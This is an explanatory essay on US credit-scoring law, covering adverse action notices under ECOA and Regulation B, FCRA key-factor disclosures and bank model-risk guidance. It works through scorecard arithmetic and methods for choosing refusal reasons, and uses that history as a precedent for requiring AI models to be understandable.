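# Credit scoring rules as a precedent for requiring AI models to be understandable

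## What did US rules require lenders to understand and explain?

Credit scoring uses statistics to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Lenders in the United States have scored applicants since the 1940s, and since the 1970s they have had to give specific reasons to anyone they refuse credit. Banks have also had to satisfy government supervisors that their own staff understand and have tested the models they use for lending. Both are legibility requirements, meaning rules that allow a firm to use a model only if people can understand or explain how it reaches its outputs.

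Legislators are considering whether to require that AI systems be understandable, and US lending has had similar rules for about fifty years. If opaque models predict better, a lender that follows such a rule gives up some profit, its competitors have a reason to look for ways around the rule, and the whole industry has a reason to lobby against it. Many people believe the US rules lasted despite these pressures, because lenders kept using simple models long after more flexible methods existed. Whether the rules were the reason depends first on what they require, which is less than is commonly thought.

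### What a credit model predicts

A credit model uses facts about an applicant to estimate the chance that they will default. Each lender defines default for itself, for instance as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. The lender fits the model to past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, uses it to rank new applicants by risk, and refuses those whose estimated risk is above a cutoff.

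The traditional credit scoring model is a scorecard, which gives points for each of a few applicant characteristics and adds them up, so anyone with the scorecard can repeat the calculation by hand. An applicant might get 55 points for a clean payment record, 20 for using most of the limit on a credit card and 30 for six years of credit history. The total is 105, so a lender with a cutoff of 120 would reject the application.

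The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the odds of default from a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the applicant's characteristics, and the b's are the weights that best fit the past data. If the weight on "missed a payment last year" is 0.7, a missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default for every applicant, whatever their other characteristics, because e to the power 0.7 is about 2. To make a scorecard, the developer divides each characteristic into bands, estimates a weight for each band, and rescales the weights into whole-number points, with more points for less risk.

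A boosted-tree model combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they missed a payment in the past year or have a card balance above half the limit, and assigns a number to each end point. The model starts from a crude prediction, fits a small tree to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats the process on the remaining errors. After several hundred rounds, the prediction is the sum of several hundred trees. This method picks up combinations of characteristics that no analyst specified in advance. For example, a missed payment may reveal much more about someone with a single new credit card than about someone twenty years into a mortgage. Each tree is easy to read, but no one can tell from the sum how much a given characteristic counts, because that differs from one applicant to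 the next.

Researchers mostly compare models by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. For example, suppose a model predicted default risks of 30% and 12% for two past borrowers who defaulted, and 20%, 8% and 5% for three who repaid. Of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model ranks all but one correctly (the 12% defaulter and the 20% repayer), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC measures only the order of the predictions, so halving all five would leave it unchanged, even though a lender who set interest rates by the halved figures would lose money.

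### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in October 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in March 1976 extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. They also added a duty to explain, which took effect a year later. Under the U.S. Code (*§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*), an applicant now has a right to a statement of the specific reasons for an adverse action.

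The Senate committee behind the amendments had two purposes, quoted at the start of *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in the Federal Reserve's compliance newsletter, Consumer Compliance Outlook. The committee wanted to deter discrimination, which it believed lenders would give up "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". It also wanted rejected applicants to learn where their credit standing fell short, for example that they had lived too short a time in the area or had recently changed jobs. Neither purpose concerned the quality of statistical models or whether a bank could understand its own.

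An adverse action is, broadly, a refusal of credit, the revocation of existing credit, or an unfavourable change in the terms of an existing account. A refusal to lend substantially the amount requested, or on substantially the terms requested, also counts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) makes an exception where the lender makes a different offer and the applicant accepts it. A lender that responds to a risky application by offering a more expensive loan therefore does not have to give reasons under this act if the applicant accepts.

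Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve, whose rules under the act are called Regulation B. In July 2011 most of that authority passed to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reissued the rules almost word for word, as its *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) explains. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the decision is adverse, the lender must either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must give the reasons within 30 days of the request.

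The regulation also requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant's score was too low. The second prohibition brought scoring systems within the duty, since a lender could otherwise have given the score as its only reason.

An official commentary accompanies the regulation, and most of the working content of the notice duty lies in it. Lenders have a strong incentive to follow it, because good-faith compliance protects them from civil liability, as the introduction to the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains. The comments on reasons kept their wording when the Bureau last amended the commentary, with effect from July 2026. Their main points are these:

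- The reasons must relate to, and accurately describe, the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness the applicant will find baffling. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
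- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" and leave out that the residence was too short.

The last point narrows the duty considerably. In 1976 the senators' example of a useful reason was a short residence in the area, but the commentary lets the lender leave out the word "short". The lender then only has to identify the factors truthfully, which does more to deter discrimination than to educate applicants. An examiner looking for discrimination can check a list of factors against the lender's files, while an applicant who reads "length of residence" has to guess what to do about it.

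The comments on mixed systems also require the stated reasons to reflect how the lender actually made the decision. Many lenders score an application and then have a person review it. If the application fails the scoring, the reasons must come from the score. If it passes and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both. Where a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

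These rules do not require anyone to understand a model as a whole. A lender could comply even if no employee could describe how its model worked, as long as it could determine which inputs counted most in each refusal. A lender using a scorecard can do this by comparing points, but doing it for boosted trees is a research problem. Consumer Compliance Outlook acknowledges that machine-learning models may rest on complex interrelationships among their inputs. It also reports the Bureau's informal view that Regulation B is flexible enough to accommodate such models, since a lender may name a factor without explaining its connection to the decision. That is correct about the form of the notice, but the flexibility does not help establish that the named factor was a principal reason, and accuracy is the one requirement the commentary does not relax.

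Examiners seem to have found more ordinary failings. In *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, Ammermann (2013), an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the common violations as mishandled incomplete applications, missing disclosures, and reasons that are inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing. She does not list a lender's choice of model among them.

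### Key factors under a second law

A refused applicant often receives a second list of factors in the same letter, required by a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. That act deals mainly with the files that credit bureaus keep on consumers. Since July 2011, an amendment in the Dodd-Frank Act (the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis) has required a lender that uses a credit score in taking an adverse action to disclose the score, the range of possible scores, and the "key factors" that lowered the score. The list can include at most four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries into the person's file.

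The definition of key factors in the U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* is stricter in one respect than anything in Regulation B, because it requires the factors to be listed in order of their effect on the consumer's score. To comply, somebody has to be able to measure how much each factor affected each individual's score.

Someone other than the lender usually identifies the factors behind a credit score. The Federal Reserve Board's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), lets a lender who buys a score from a credit bureau pass on the bureau's factors, since the bureau is in the best position to identify them. The Board rejected lenders' requests to list only factors with a substantial effect and to skip the disclosure when the score was not the main cause of the refusal. Lenders must make the disclosure if the score played any part in the decision. A lender's own proprietary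 score can also require disclosure if it meets the statutory definition of a credit score. That definition excludes mortgage underwriting systems that weigh other matters, such as the down payment, along with credit information.

The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision, and a lender cannot substitute one list for the other. Ammermann gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan because of the applicant's income, employment or residence, which may not have affected the credit score. The lender must then report the factors behind the score and, separately, its actual reasons for refusing the loan.

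### What bank supervisors expected

Both notice laws are meant to inform applicants. A second set of rules is aimed at the bank itself and grew out of a worry about losses, because a bank that lends using a bad model can fail. US bank supervisors send examiners into banks and criticise what they find, and they publish guidance on what the examiners will look for. Guidance does not have the force of a statute, but a bank that ignores it can expect criticism at its next examination.

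In May 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, sent their chief executives a bulletin on credit scoring. Use of the models had grown enormously, and examiners had found untrained staff, information systems too weak to track a model's performance, and scorecards applied to products or regions they were not built for (OCC 1997). Some banks overrode their models so often that the scores meant little. The bulletin instructed management to "understand the credit scoring models thoroughly", validate them regularly, review how overridden decisions turned out, and act when performance declined. The accompanying press release (OCC 1997) extended the advice to models bought from vendors and called on banks to compare actual with expected performance.

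"Understand thoroughly" is about as direct a requirement for understandable models as one could write, but the bulletin's main text doesn't define it. The phrase hardly needed a definition in 1997. The bulletin treats "credit scoring models" and "score cards" as the same thing, and a manager who had read the points table could fairly claim to understand the model.

In April 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and OCC issued a much fuller statement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered every kind of model in a bank, including those used for lending, trading and capital planning. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded it in April 2026.

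The 2011 guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. The agencies wrote that this risk rises with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its impact. Their guiding principle for managing it was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. These people need technical skill, enough standing in the bank that others act on their findings, and an incentive to find fault, which is stronger if they did not build the model.

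The formal part of the challenge is validation by staff with no stake in the result. The guidance divides it into three elements. An evaluation of conceptual soundness examines the design: the theory, the data, the choice of variables and the evidence for each. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as customers and markets change, partly by benchmarking it against other models. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers went on to do, and includes back-testing on a period that the developers did not use. Banks need to document all of this in enough detail for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints until it has fixed them. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should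 reject the model.

### A boosted-tree model meets the guidance

A hypothetical bank in 2015 wants to replace its credit card scorecard with a boosted-tree model that ranks borrowers better on past data. The scorecard has 12 characteristics with five bands each, so 60 numbers describe it completely. The model has 150 inputs and 500 trees. Each tree applies up to three tests in a row, so it can contain up to seven tests and eight end values. The whole model can therefore contain up to 3,500 tests and 4,000 end values.

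Outcomes analysis is the easiest requirement for the tree-based model to meet. The validators take a year of accounts that the developers never used, compare predicted with actual defaults, and check whether the model's advantage holds up. They don't need to see how the model works inside, so a complicated model can pass as easily as a simple one. But if the predictions are wrong, the guidance asks the bank to establish whether the cause was an omitted factor, a mistake about how inputs combine, or chance. An analyst can often trace the error to one band in a model with 60 numbers, but it may have no single source in a model with 4,000 end values spread over trees that each correct the ones before.

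Conceptual soundness is harder to show. The validators must see evidence for both the method and the variables. A large research literature supports the method, but the variables are harder to defend. A scorecard developer chose 12 of them and can justify each one, including the direction in which it moves the score, whereas the fitting procedure, rather than anyone at the bank, selected the 3,500 questions. Under the guidance, the judgement behind a design should also be consistent with published research and "sound industry practice". If most banks use scorecards, industry practice supports the scorecard, and the first bank to depart from it has more to justify than later ones will. This favours the older method, though the agencies may not have intended that effect.

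The next test is sensitivity analysis, in which validators make small changes to the inputs and check that the output stays within an expected range. A tree model's output changes in jumps. Raising the share of a card limit in use from 49% to 51% can cross a threshold in dozens of trees at once, while raising it from 51% to 60% may change nothing. Scorecards also jump at the edges of their bands, but a person set those edges and they are printed on the card. The guidance also suggests varying several inputs together, to find unexpected interactions that are "complex and not intuitively clear". Any one tree can combine three inputs, and the 150 inputs form 11,175 pairs and 551,300 triples, so validators can sample the combinations but cannot inspect them all. Suppose they find that, among people with short credit histories, predicted risk falls slightly between the second missed payment and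 the third. This could be a real pattern or an accident of the data, and to call it unexpected they need some prior idea of what to expect. The guidance treats surprising interactions as a warning sign, but interactions are a large part of why the model predicts better, and testing cannot remove this conflict.

Documentation poses a similar difficulty. The bank could print all 500 trees, but that complete record would not help a reader understand the model. It could instead describe the training procedure, list the inputs, and chart how predicted risk varies on average with each input. A reader would then understand how the bank built the model and roughly how it behaves. The validators, and then the examiner, must judge whether that amounts to understanding "how the model operates". Effective challenge requires people who know the method about as well as the developers do but are not the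 developers themselves. A large bank can hire such people, but a small one may not be able to.

Monitoring mostly becomes more expensive, because 150 data feeds can break or drift instead of 12. The old scorecard is a natural benchmark, and under the guidance, the bank should investigate when the model and its benchmark disagree. To do that, it has to find out why the model scored these particular applicants as it did. The notice duty means it has to find this out for each person it refuses, too. The commentary to Regulation B gives two example methods for selecting the reasons for a refusal. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, but a boosted-tree model does not assign a score to each factor. The bank would need a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method computes after training, and would have to satisfy itself that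 the account was accurate.

The guidance never forbade the model. A determined bank could test it heavily, limit it to a segment of customers, run it alongside the scorecard for a year, and document what it did not know. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended such measures for models with known weaknesses. They also accepted some opacity in vendor models. If a vendor withheld its code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Testing how a model behaved could therefore partly make up for not knowing how it worked. The examiner decided how far, and the bank could not know that decision until it had spent the money.

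### No permitted list, and an uneven reach

Neither the notice duty nor the supervisory guidance specifies which types of model lenders may or may not use. Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes", a description that fits both scorecards and boosted trees. To qualify, developers must use "accepted statistical principles and methodology" and revalidate the system periodically. A system that falls short is still legal, but the regulation treats it as a judgmental system, the category that covers a loan officer's opinion, and puts tighter limits on using the applicant's age as a predictor. The 2011 guidance defines a model more broadly, as any quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and neither text requires or recommends logistic regression.

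The rules differ in whom they cover. The notice duty covers nearly all lenders. Under the CFPB commentary, it applies to both commercial and personal credit, whatever the type of lender and whether a person or a scoring system makes the decision. The Bureau's version of the regulation excludes some motor dealers, but the act still covers them. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally, and a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing. The key-factor duty covers only consumers, and only when the lender used a credit score.

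Supervisory guidance applies directly only to banking institutions. The 1997 bulletin covered national banks and, from November 2015, federal savings associations. The 2011 guidance covered institutions supervised by the OCC or the Federal Reserve, including bank holding companies. In *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the San Francisco Fed told banks in its district to apply the guidance according to their size, their complexity and how much they used models, so a community bank with a few simple models had less to do. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller state banks, did not sign the 2011 guidance. The guidance affected nonbank lenders, such as online companies that make personal loans with investors' money, only indirectly, when a bank bought a lender's model and had to validate it as a vendor product. A nonbank lender could use the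 boosted-tree model without an independent validator or an examiner reviewing it but, like a bank, had to give every applicant it refused specific and accurate reasons.

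## How does a scorecard produce reasons for a refusal?

A lender that uses a scorecard finds its reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points with a benchmark, such as the average points of people it approved. Anyone with the figures can repeat the arithmetic. But the lender has to choose the benchmark, and the choice can change which reasons rank highest.

### From past loans to points

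A developer starts by sorting past borrowers into bands, called bins, for each characteristic. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers, of whom 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted, and sorts the borrowers by utilisation, the share of their card limits in use.

| Utilisation | Repaid | Defaulted | Share of all repayers | Share of all defaulters | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
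| Below 30% | 4,500 | 200 | 50% | 20% | −0.92 |
| 30% to 70% | 2,700 | 300 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 70% | 1,800 | 500 | 20% | 50% | +0.92 |

The last column measures how much more common a band is among defaulters than among repayers:

WoE = ln(share of all defaulters in the band / share of all repayers in the band)

Half of the defaulters used more than 70% of their limits, compared with a fifth of the repayers. The ratio of these shares is 2.5, and its natural logarithm, 0.92, is the band's weight. The odds of default in that band (500 to 1,800) are therefore 2.5 times the odds in the whole sample (1,000 to 9,000). A weight of zero means that the band does not change the estimated risk. Some textbooks divide the repayers' share by the defaulters' share instead, which reverses the signs of the weights.

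Choosing the bands takes some judgement. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a conventional scorecard from 10,459 anonymised records of people who had asked for a credit line secured on their home. The scoring company FICO supplied the data. A program proposed the bands by splitting each numerical characteristic for as long as a new split raised its information value by at least 5%. Information value sums up how well a characteristic separates defaulters from repayers:

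IV = Σ (share of defaulters − share of repayers) × WoE

For the utilisation table it comes to 0.55. The analysts then corrected the program's bands by hand. The default rate did not rise or fall steadily across the bands for the number of months since an applicant last fell behind on a payment. FICO had asked for a steady trend on this characteristic, so the analysts merged the second and third bands. They remark that a developer would otherwise have to explain the irregularity to stakeholders and regulators. A finished scorecard is easy to defend partly because its developers have already removed patterns they would have struggled to explain.

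The developer next replaces each borrower's characteristics with the weights of evidence of their bands, and fits a logistic regression to them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁WoE₁ + b₂WoE₂ + … + bₖWoEₖ

The characteristics overlap, since people who have used up their card limits have often missed payments too. The regression usually shrinks the b's, which avoids counting the same trouble twice. If each characteristic carried separate information about default, every b would be close to 1 and the developer could just add up the evidence. Bücker and colleagues added characteristics one at a time, stopped when the next would have contributed too little, and ended with 16.

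The last step turns log-odds into points. The developer picks a score to stand for some level of risk and the number of points that doubles the odds of repayment. Bücker and colleagues chose a score of 500 for odds of 50 (fifty repayers for each defaulter) and 20 points to double the odds, which gives:

score = offset + factor × ln((1 − p) / p)

factor = 20 / ln 2 ≈ 28.85

offset = 500 − 28.85 × ln 50 ≈ 387.1

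A score of 520 then means odds of 100 to 1, and 540 means 200 to 1. Substituting the regression into the score gives the points for each band of characteristic j:

points = (offset − factor × b₀) / k − factor × bⱼ × WoEⱼ

Suppose the card has 12 characteristics, b₀ is −2.2 and the coefficient on utilisation is 0.8. The three utilisation bands are then worth 59, 38 and 16 points.

The first term in that formula is a constant, which the developer has divided equally among the characteristics for convenience. The developer could instead add 10 points to every utilisation band and take 10 from every account-age band without changing any applicant's total. The overall scale is also arbitrary. In an example from the software company MathWorks, totals run from −1.31 to 3.07 until the user rescales them to a range of 300 to 850. So an applicant's 16 points for utilisation count against the applicant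 only by comparison with the points that somebody else received, or could have received.

### Why the total splits exactly

Once the lender has a benchmark, a scorecard divides the applicant's shortfall into one part per characteristic, with nothing left over:

benchmark total − applicant's total = Σ (benchmark points − applicant's points, for each characteristic)

The arbitrary constants cancel because they appear in both the benchmark's points and the applicant's. The formula also holds when the benchmark is a group average, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each part depends on one characteristic alone, so the lender never has to ask how much utilisation would have mattered if the payment record had been different. That question has no single answer in a model such as boosted trees, where characteristics interact. Bücker and colleagues list this separation of characteristics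 as one of three reasons why logistic regression remains popular in lending, along with the fact that auditors know how to read it and that a bank can monitor it one variable at a time.

The exact split depends on a simplified view of risk. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a utilisation of 85% receives the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. If high utilisation is a worse sign in the short file, the scorecard cannot reflect that. The stated reason can therefore accurately explain the score, which is all the notice duty requires, without explaining well why this borrower is risky.

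### One refusal, three rankings

A hypothetical lender uses a scorecard with four characteristics and a pass mark of 145. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 85. The table gives the applicant's points and three possible benchmarks, with the shortfall against each benchmark in brackets.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
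| Missed payments | 20 | 50 (30) | 60 (40) | 75 (55) |
| Card utilisation | 15 | 35 (20) | 40 (25) | 60 (45) |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 25 (15) | 45 (35) | 70 (60) |
| Recent inquiries | 40 | 38 (−2) | 42 (2) | 50 (10) |
| Total | 85 | 148 (63) | 187 (102) | 255 (170) |

Regulation B does not prescribe a benchmark. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the official commentary on notices, allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For this applicant, those are missed payments, then utilisation, then account age. Recent inquiries are not a reason, because the applicant did slightly better on them than that average.

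The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants. Missed payments are still the top reason, but account age now ranks above utilisation, because applicants in general have much older accounts than those who only just pass. Inquiries also become a small negative, at two points out of 102. A lender that routinely listed four reasons would include them, even though the applicant scored better on inquiries than the typical applicant who only just passes. Such a small difference can hardly be a principal reason for refusal, but the commentary sets no minimum size.

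Many lenders and scoring companies instead use "points below maximum", which compares the applicant's score on each characteristic with the best attainable score. Davies's *Credit score reasons*, a software help page for loan officers, describes each reason as explaining why the score "isn't as good as it could be". Oracle's lending software appears to work similarly. The lender enters a maximum value for each scoring parameter, and the system picks four reasons from weighted parameter values. For the hypothetical applicant, the method moves account age to the top with a shortfall of 60 points, ahead of missed payments (55) and utilisation (45).

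Account age rises in the ranking because hardly anyone near the pass mark scores well on it. People who narrowly passed are typically 45 points below the maximum on account age, but only 25 below it on missed payments. The typical narrowly approved borrower therefore shares three-quarters of the applicant's shortfall on account age. The ranking still has some merit, because the applicant needs 60 more points and account age is the only characteristic that could supply all of them, though only after years of waiting.

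The method is probably popular more for its convenience. A lender can read the maximum points off the scorecard, needs no data on other applicants, and doesn't have to recalculate anything when it moves its pass mark. A credit bureau that sells one score to thousands of lenders cannot use the average just above the pass mark, because each lender sets its own pass mark. The bureau still has to rank the key factors behind the score, so it needs a benchmark that does not depend on any lender's decision.

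Points below maximum is widely used, but it is not entirely clear that it satisfies Regulation B. The commentary names two methods and accepts any other whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either, but it does not define similarity. In this refusal, the ranking differs from the all-applicant ranking only in the order of the top two, so the lender would have a fair argument that the results are similar enough. The argument would be weaker for a card with more characteristics, several of which had top bands that few people reach. The CFPB's sample refusal notice for lenders that use scoring also introduces the list with "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were", which fits a comparison with an average but not with the maximum.

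These differences would not show in a notice with three reasons, because each method selects the same three characteristics and Regulation B does not require the lender to rank them. The disagreement matters more on a real card with 16 characteristics and room for four reasons, where the ranking determines which characteristics the applicant hears about. Even in this example, a lender that gave two reasons would name missed payments and utilisation under one of the commentary's methods, and missed payments and account age under the other. Both notices would comply with the ban on omitting a principal reason, although each omits a factor that the other gives as a principal reason.

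The reasons depend on how the lender divides behaviour into characteristics, as well as on the choice of benchmark. If the lender had split missed payments into two characteristics, one for payments 30 days late and one for payments 90 days late, the 30-point shortfall against people who narrowly passed might have become two shortfalls of 15. Utilisation, with a shortfall of 20 points, would then be the top reason, even though the applicant's behaviour and score were the same.

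A lender could also compare the applicant only with successful applicants who resemble them. Someone who passed with the same 20 points for missed payments must have earned at least 125 on the other three characteristics, on which this applicant earned 65. Missed payments would no longer be a reason for the refusal, because both people scored the same on them. Sudjianto and Burakov found the same kind of reversal with a boosted-tree model and simulated credit records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53%. Delinquency was the leading reason when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. The leading reason became revolving credit (card balances, limits and utilisation taken together) when they used the same model to compare the same applicant with people who had more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation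 of 27%.

So even a model that anyone can calculate by hand does not give a unique principal reason for each refusal. The scorecard fixes how many points the applicant received for each characteristic, but which reasons count as principal depends on what those points are compared with. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the purpose of the notice can narrow the choice of comparison. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender did not approve them, so the natural comparison is with someone who was approved. A benchmark close to the pass mark also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, while a comparison with an excellent borrower shows them standards they did not have to meet. This seems right, and in the worked refusal it counts against measuring shortfalls from the maximum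 points. As a reading of the present rules it goes too far, since the commentary equally accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused.

The scorecard makes it possible to check the lender's answer. Once the lender has named its method, an examiner with the points table and the averages can recompute the reasons for any refusal and will get the same list. The lender still has some freedom to favour a method that yields reasons it is comfortable giving, but it chooses the method once, in the open, and cannot easily adjust the reasons case by case.

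### What the applicant can do with the notice

The CFPB's sample notice gives four reasons: "Insufficient bank references", "Type of occupation", "Insufficient credit experience" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". The two that begin with "Insufficient" imply that having more would have helped. None of the four shows how many points the applicant lost, how far the total fell below the pass mark, or what would have to change for a new application to succeed. A notice with this little detail is enough because the lender only has to name the factors.

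For the hypothetical applicant with 85 points, utilisation is the obvious thing to work on, because a borrower can pay down a card within months. Suppose the applicant pays off enough to earn the maximum 60 points for utilisation, and stops applying for credit until recent inquiries also earn their maximum of 50. The total rises to 140, and the lender refuses again. The applicant cannot pass until the missed payments are further in the past or the accounts are older. The lender could work this out from the scorecard in a few seconds, but no rule requires it to, and all three methods would have produced a notice that listed utilisation with the other reasons but left this out.

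Lenders often do not write the reasons themselves. FICO (2013) published standard lists of reason codes and statements for its scores at the major US credit bureaus, for lenders to use when taking adverse action or answering customers' questions. The company believed that regulators were "likely to be satisfied" with the statements, and recommended that lenders consult it and their lawyers before changing any. Fixed wording protects the lender, but two people with very different problems can receive the same statement.

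A lender could disclose far more than a list of principal reasons. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes a scenario in which a refused applicant receives the whole points table, along with their total of 201 and the threshold of 210. The applicant can then see that they were nine points short and look for the easiest way to gain them. One version of the table awards 39 points to men and 37 to women. A list of principal reasons could easily miss this discrimination, because a two-point difference would rarely rank among the top four reasons, although it would decide some cases near the threshold. Lenders have reasons not to disclose the table, since competitors could copy it and applicants could do just enough to reach a higher-scoring band.

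There is little direct evidence on whether applicants understand the notices they now get or act on them. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) describes small surveys that asked people to write explanations for a loan refusal. Fifty participants saw examples of broad features that an AI system might use, such as credit history, and gave no reasons beyond those features. Another 50, who saw no examples, gave many different explanations. The result is only suggestive, because the participants were inventing reasons for a study, but applicants may similarly assume that the factors on a notice are the only reasons for the refusal.

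Bare reasons are probably most useful to people whose credit files contain mistakes. Someone who has not applied for credit in two years and reads "number of recent inquiries" has cause to order their credit report, even without knowing the direction or size of the effect. Shanklin and colleagues say that one purpose of the notice is to help correct errors, and the choice of method can matter a great deal for this purpose. If the hypothetical applicant's card balance were wrong, a two-reason notice would list the balance if it were based on the average just above the pass mark, but not if it were based on all applicants or on maximum points.

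## Was it the law that kept lenders on scorecards?

The law was probably one reason among several, and the evidence that it was the main one is weak. Equal-credit law gave lenders a reason to adopt scorecards in the 1970s. When more flexible models reached the market in the 1990s, the duty to tell applicants why they were denied credit gave lenders a reason to avoid those models, but lenders also had commercial and technical reasons to keep scorecards. If scorecards predicted default nearly as well as anything else, lenders gave up little by following the rules. The rules' long survival would then be poor evidence that a law requiring understandable models can last when lenders have to give up a lot to comply.

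### The law first helped scorecards spread

In the mid-1970s, the practical alternative to a scorecard was a loan officer's judgement. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the scoring company Fair Isaac (now FICO), shows that Congress distrusted both. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who spoke for the House subcommittee behind the 1974 act, wanted lenders to look at each applicant's creditworthiness "not as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". The US Commission on Civil Rights advised that lenders should not use statistical findings at all. They had some cause for concern, as a Federal Trade Commission official described a scoring system that might give a white applicant seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a black applicant none. The lender, Household Finance, replied that the system was a short-lived test it had dropped in 1970.

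The fullest defence of scoring came from Montgomery Ward, a retailer that made about half of its $3.62 billion in 1974 sales on credit. Its assistant credit manager told Congress in 1975 that the company used 26 scorecards, each with about 12 factors. He contrasted them with "blackballing", the old practice of refusing everyone in a suspect group. Some banks were then turning away all card applicants over 65, including a retired couple with $50,000 in securities and almost no debt. He argued that a scorecard could not do this because no single characteristic decided the outcome. Poon traces the technical content of his testimony to Fair Isaac, which had supplied Ward's scorecards since the early 1960s.

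The ban on discrimination covered scorecards, but officials enforced it in a way that favoured lenders who used them. The officials borrowed employment law's test for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a legally protected group. The complainant must first show that a practice has this effect. The lender can then respond that the practice is related to creditworthiness, and the complainant can reply that a less harmful practice would serve the lender equally well. To show that its practice was related to creditworthiness, a lender with a scorecard could produce default rates for each band of each characteristic, while a lender that relied on its loan officers' impressions had much less evidence.

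In a 1976 article in *Banking*, the American Bankers Association's magazine, the lawyer Roland Brandel warned that subjective methods of evaluating applicants "are invitations to costly lawsuits", and that badly designed scoring systems were too. The magazine's editors told any bank with a significant volume of consumer loans and no scoring system that it "had better start doing so – fast, and well". By 1978, according to Fair Isaac's co-founder Bill Fair, lenders were using scoring systems in 20% to 30% of the tens of millions of credit decisions they made each year. Robert Sanderson, who had worked at the company since about 1970, later told Poon that the act had forced some reluctant lenders to adopt scoring, because scoring let them show that their decisions were consistent.

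This is good evidence that the law helped, but it doesn't show how much. Fair and Sanderson both worked for the main seller of scorecards, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the one from 1978. According to an internal company history, attitudes to scoring also improved in about 1972, two years before the act. In 1972, a national commission on consumer finance endorsed scoring but rejected requiring it, because small lenders could not afford it.

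Poon discusses the ban on discrimination more than the notice duty, but one episode in her history concerns the notices. Fair Isaac had written a reason code to help lenders explain refusals, and it revealed that scoring used geography. The code caused enough offence to prompt a bill against "credit card redlining", meaning refusals based on where applicants lived, and Fair had to defend his methods at a Senate hearing in 1978. The duty to give reasons had exposed an input that the public disliked, but a lender could respond to that kind of pressure by dropping the input and keeping the same type of model.

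### Did the notice duty keep neural networks out of lending?

By the early 1990s, banks could buy neural networks, models that pass their inputs through layers of simple calculating units and can learn combinations of inputs that nobody specified. Few banks seem to have used them to decide loan applications. American Banker's *Credit Scoring's Uses Expand as It Gains Acceptance*, a trade-press article from the mid-1990s, reported that many in the industry found neural networks difficult to use. An executive at Fair Isaac, which sold "more traditional scoring techniques", told the newspaper that the biggest lenders, including Bank of America and NationsBank, had all gone back to them. Neither he nor the article mentioned the law as a reason.

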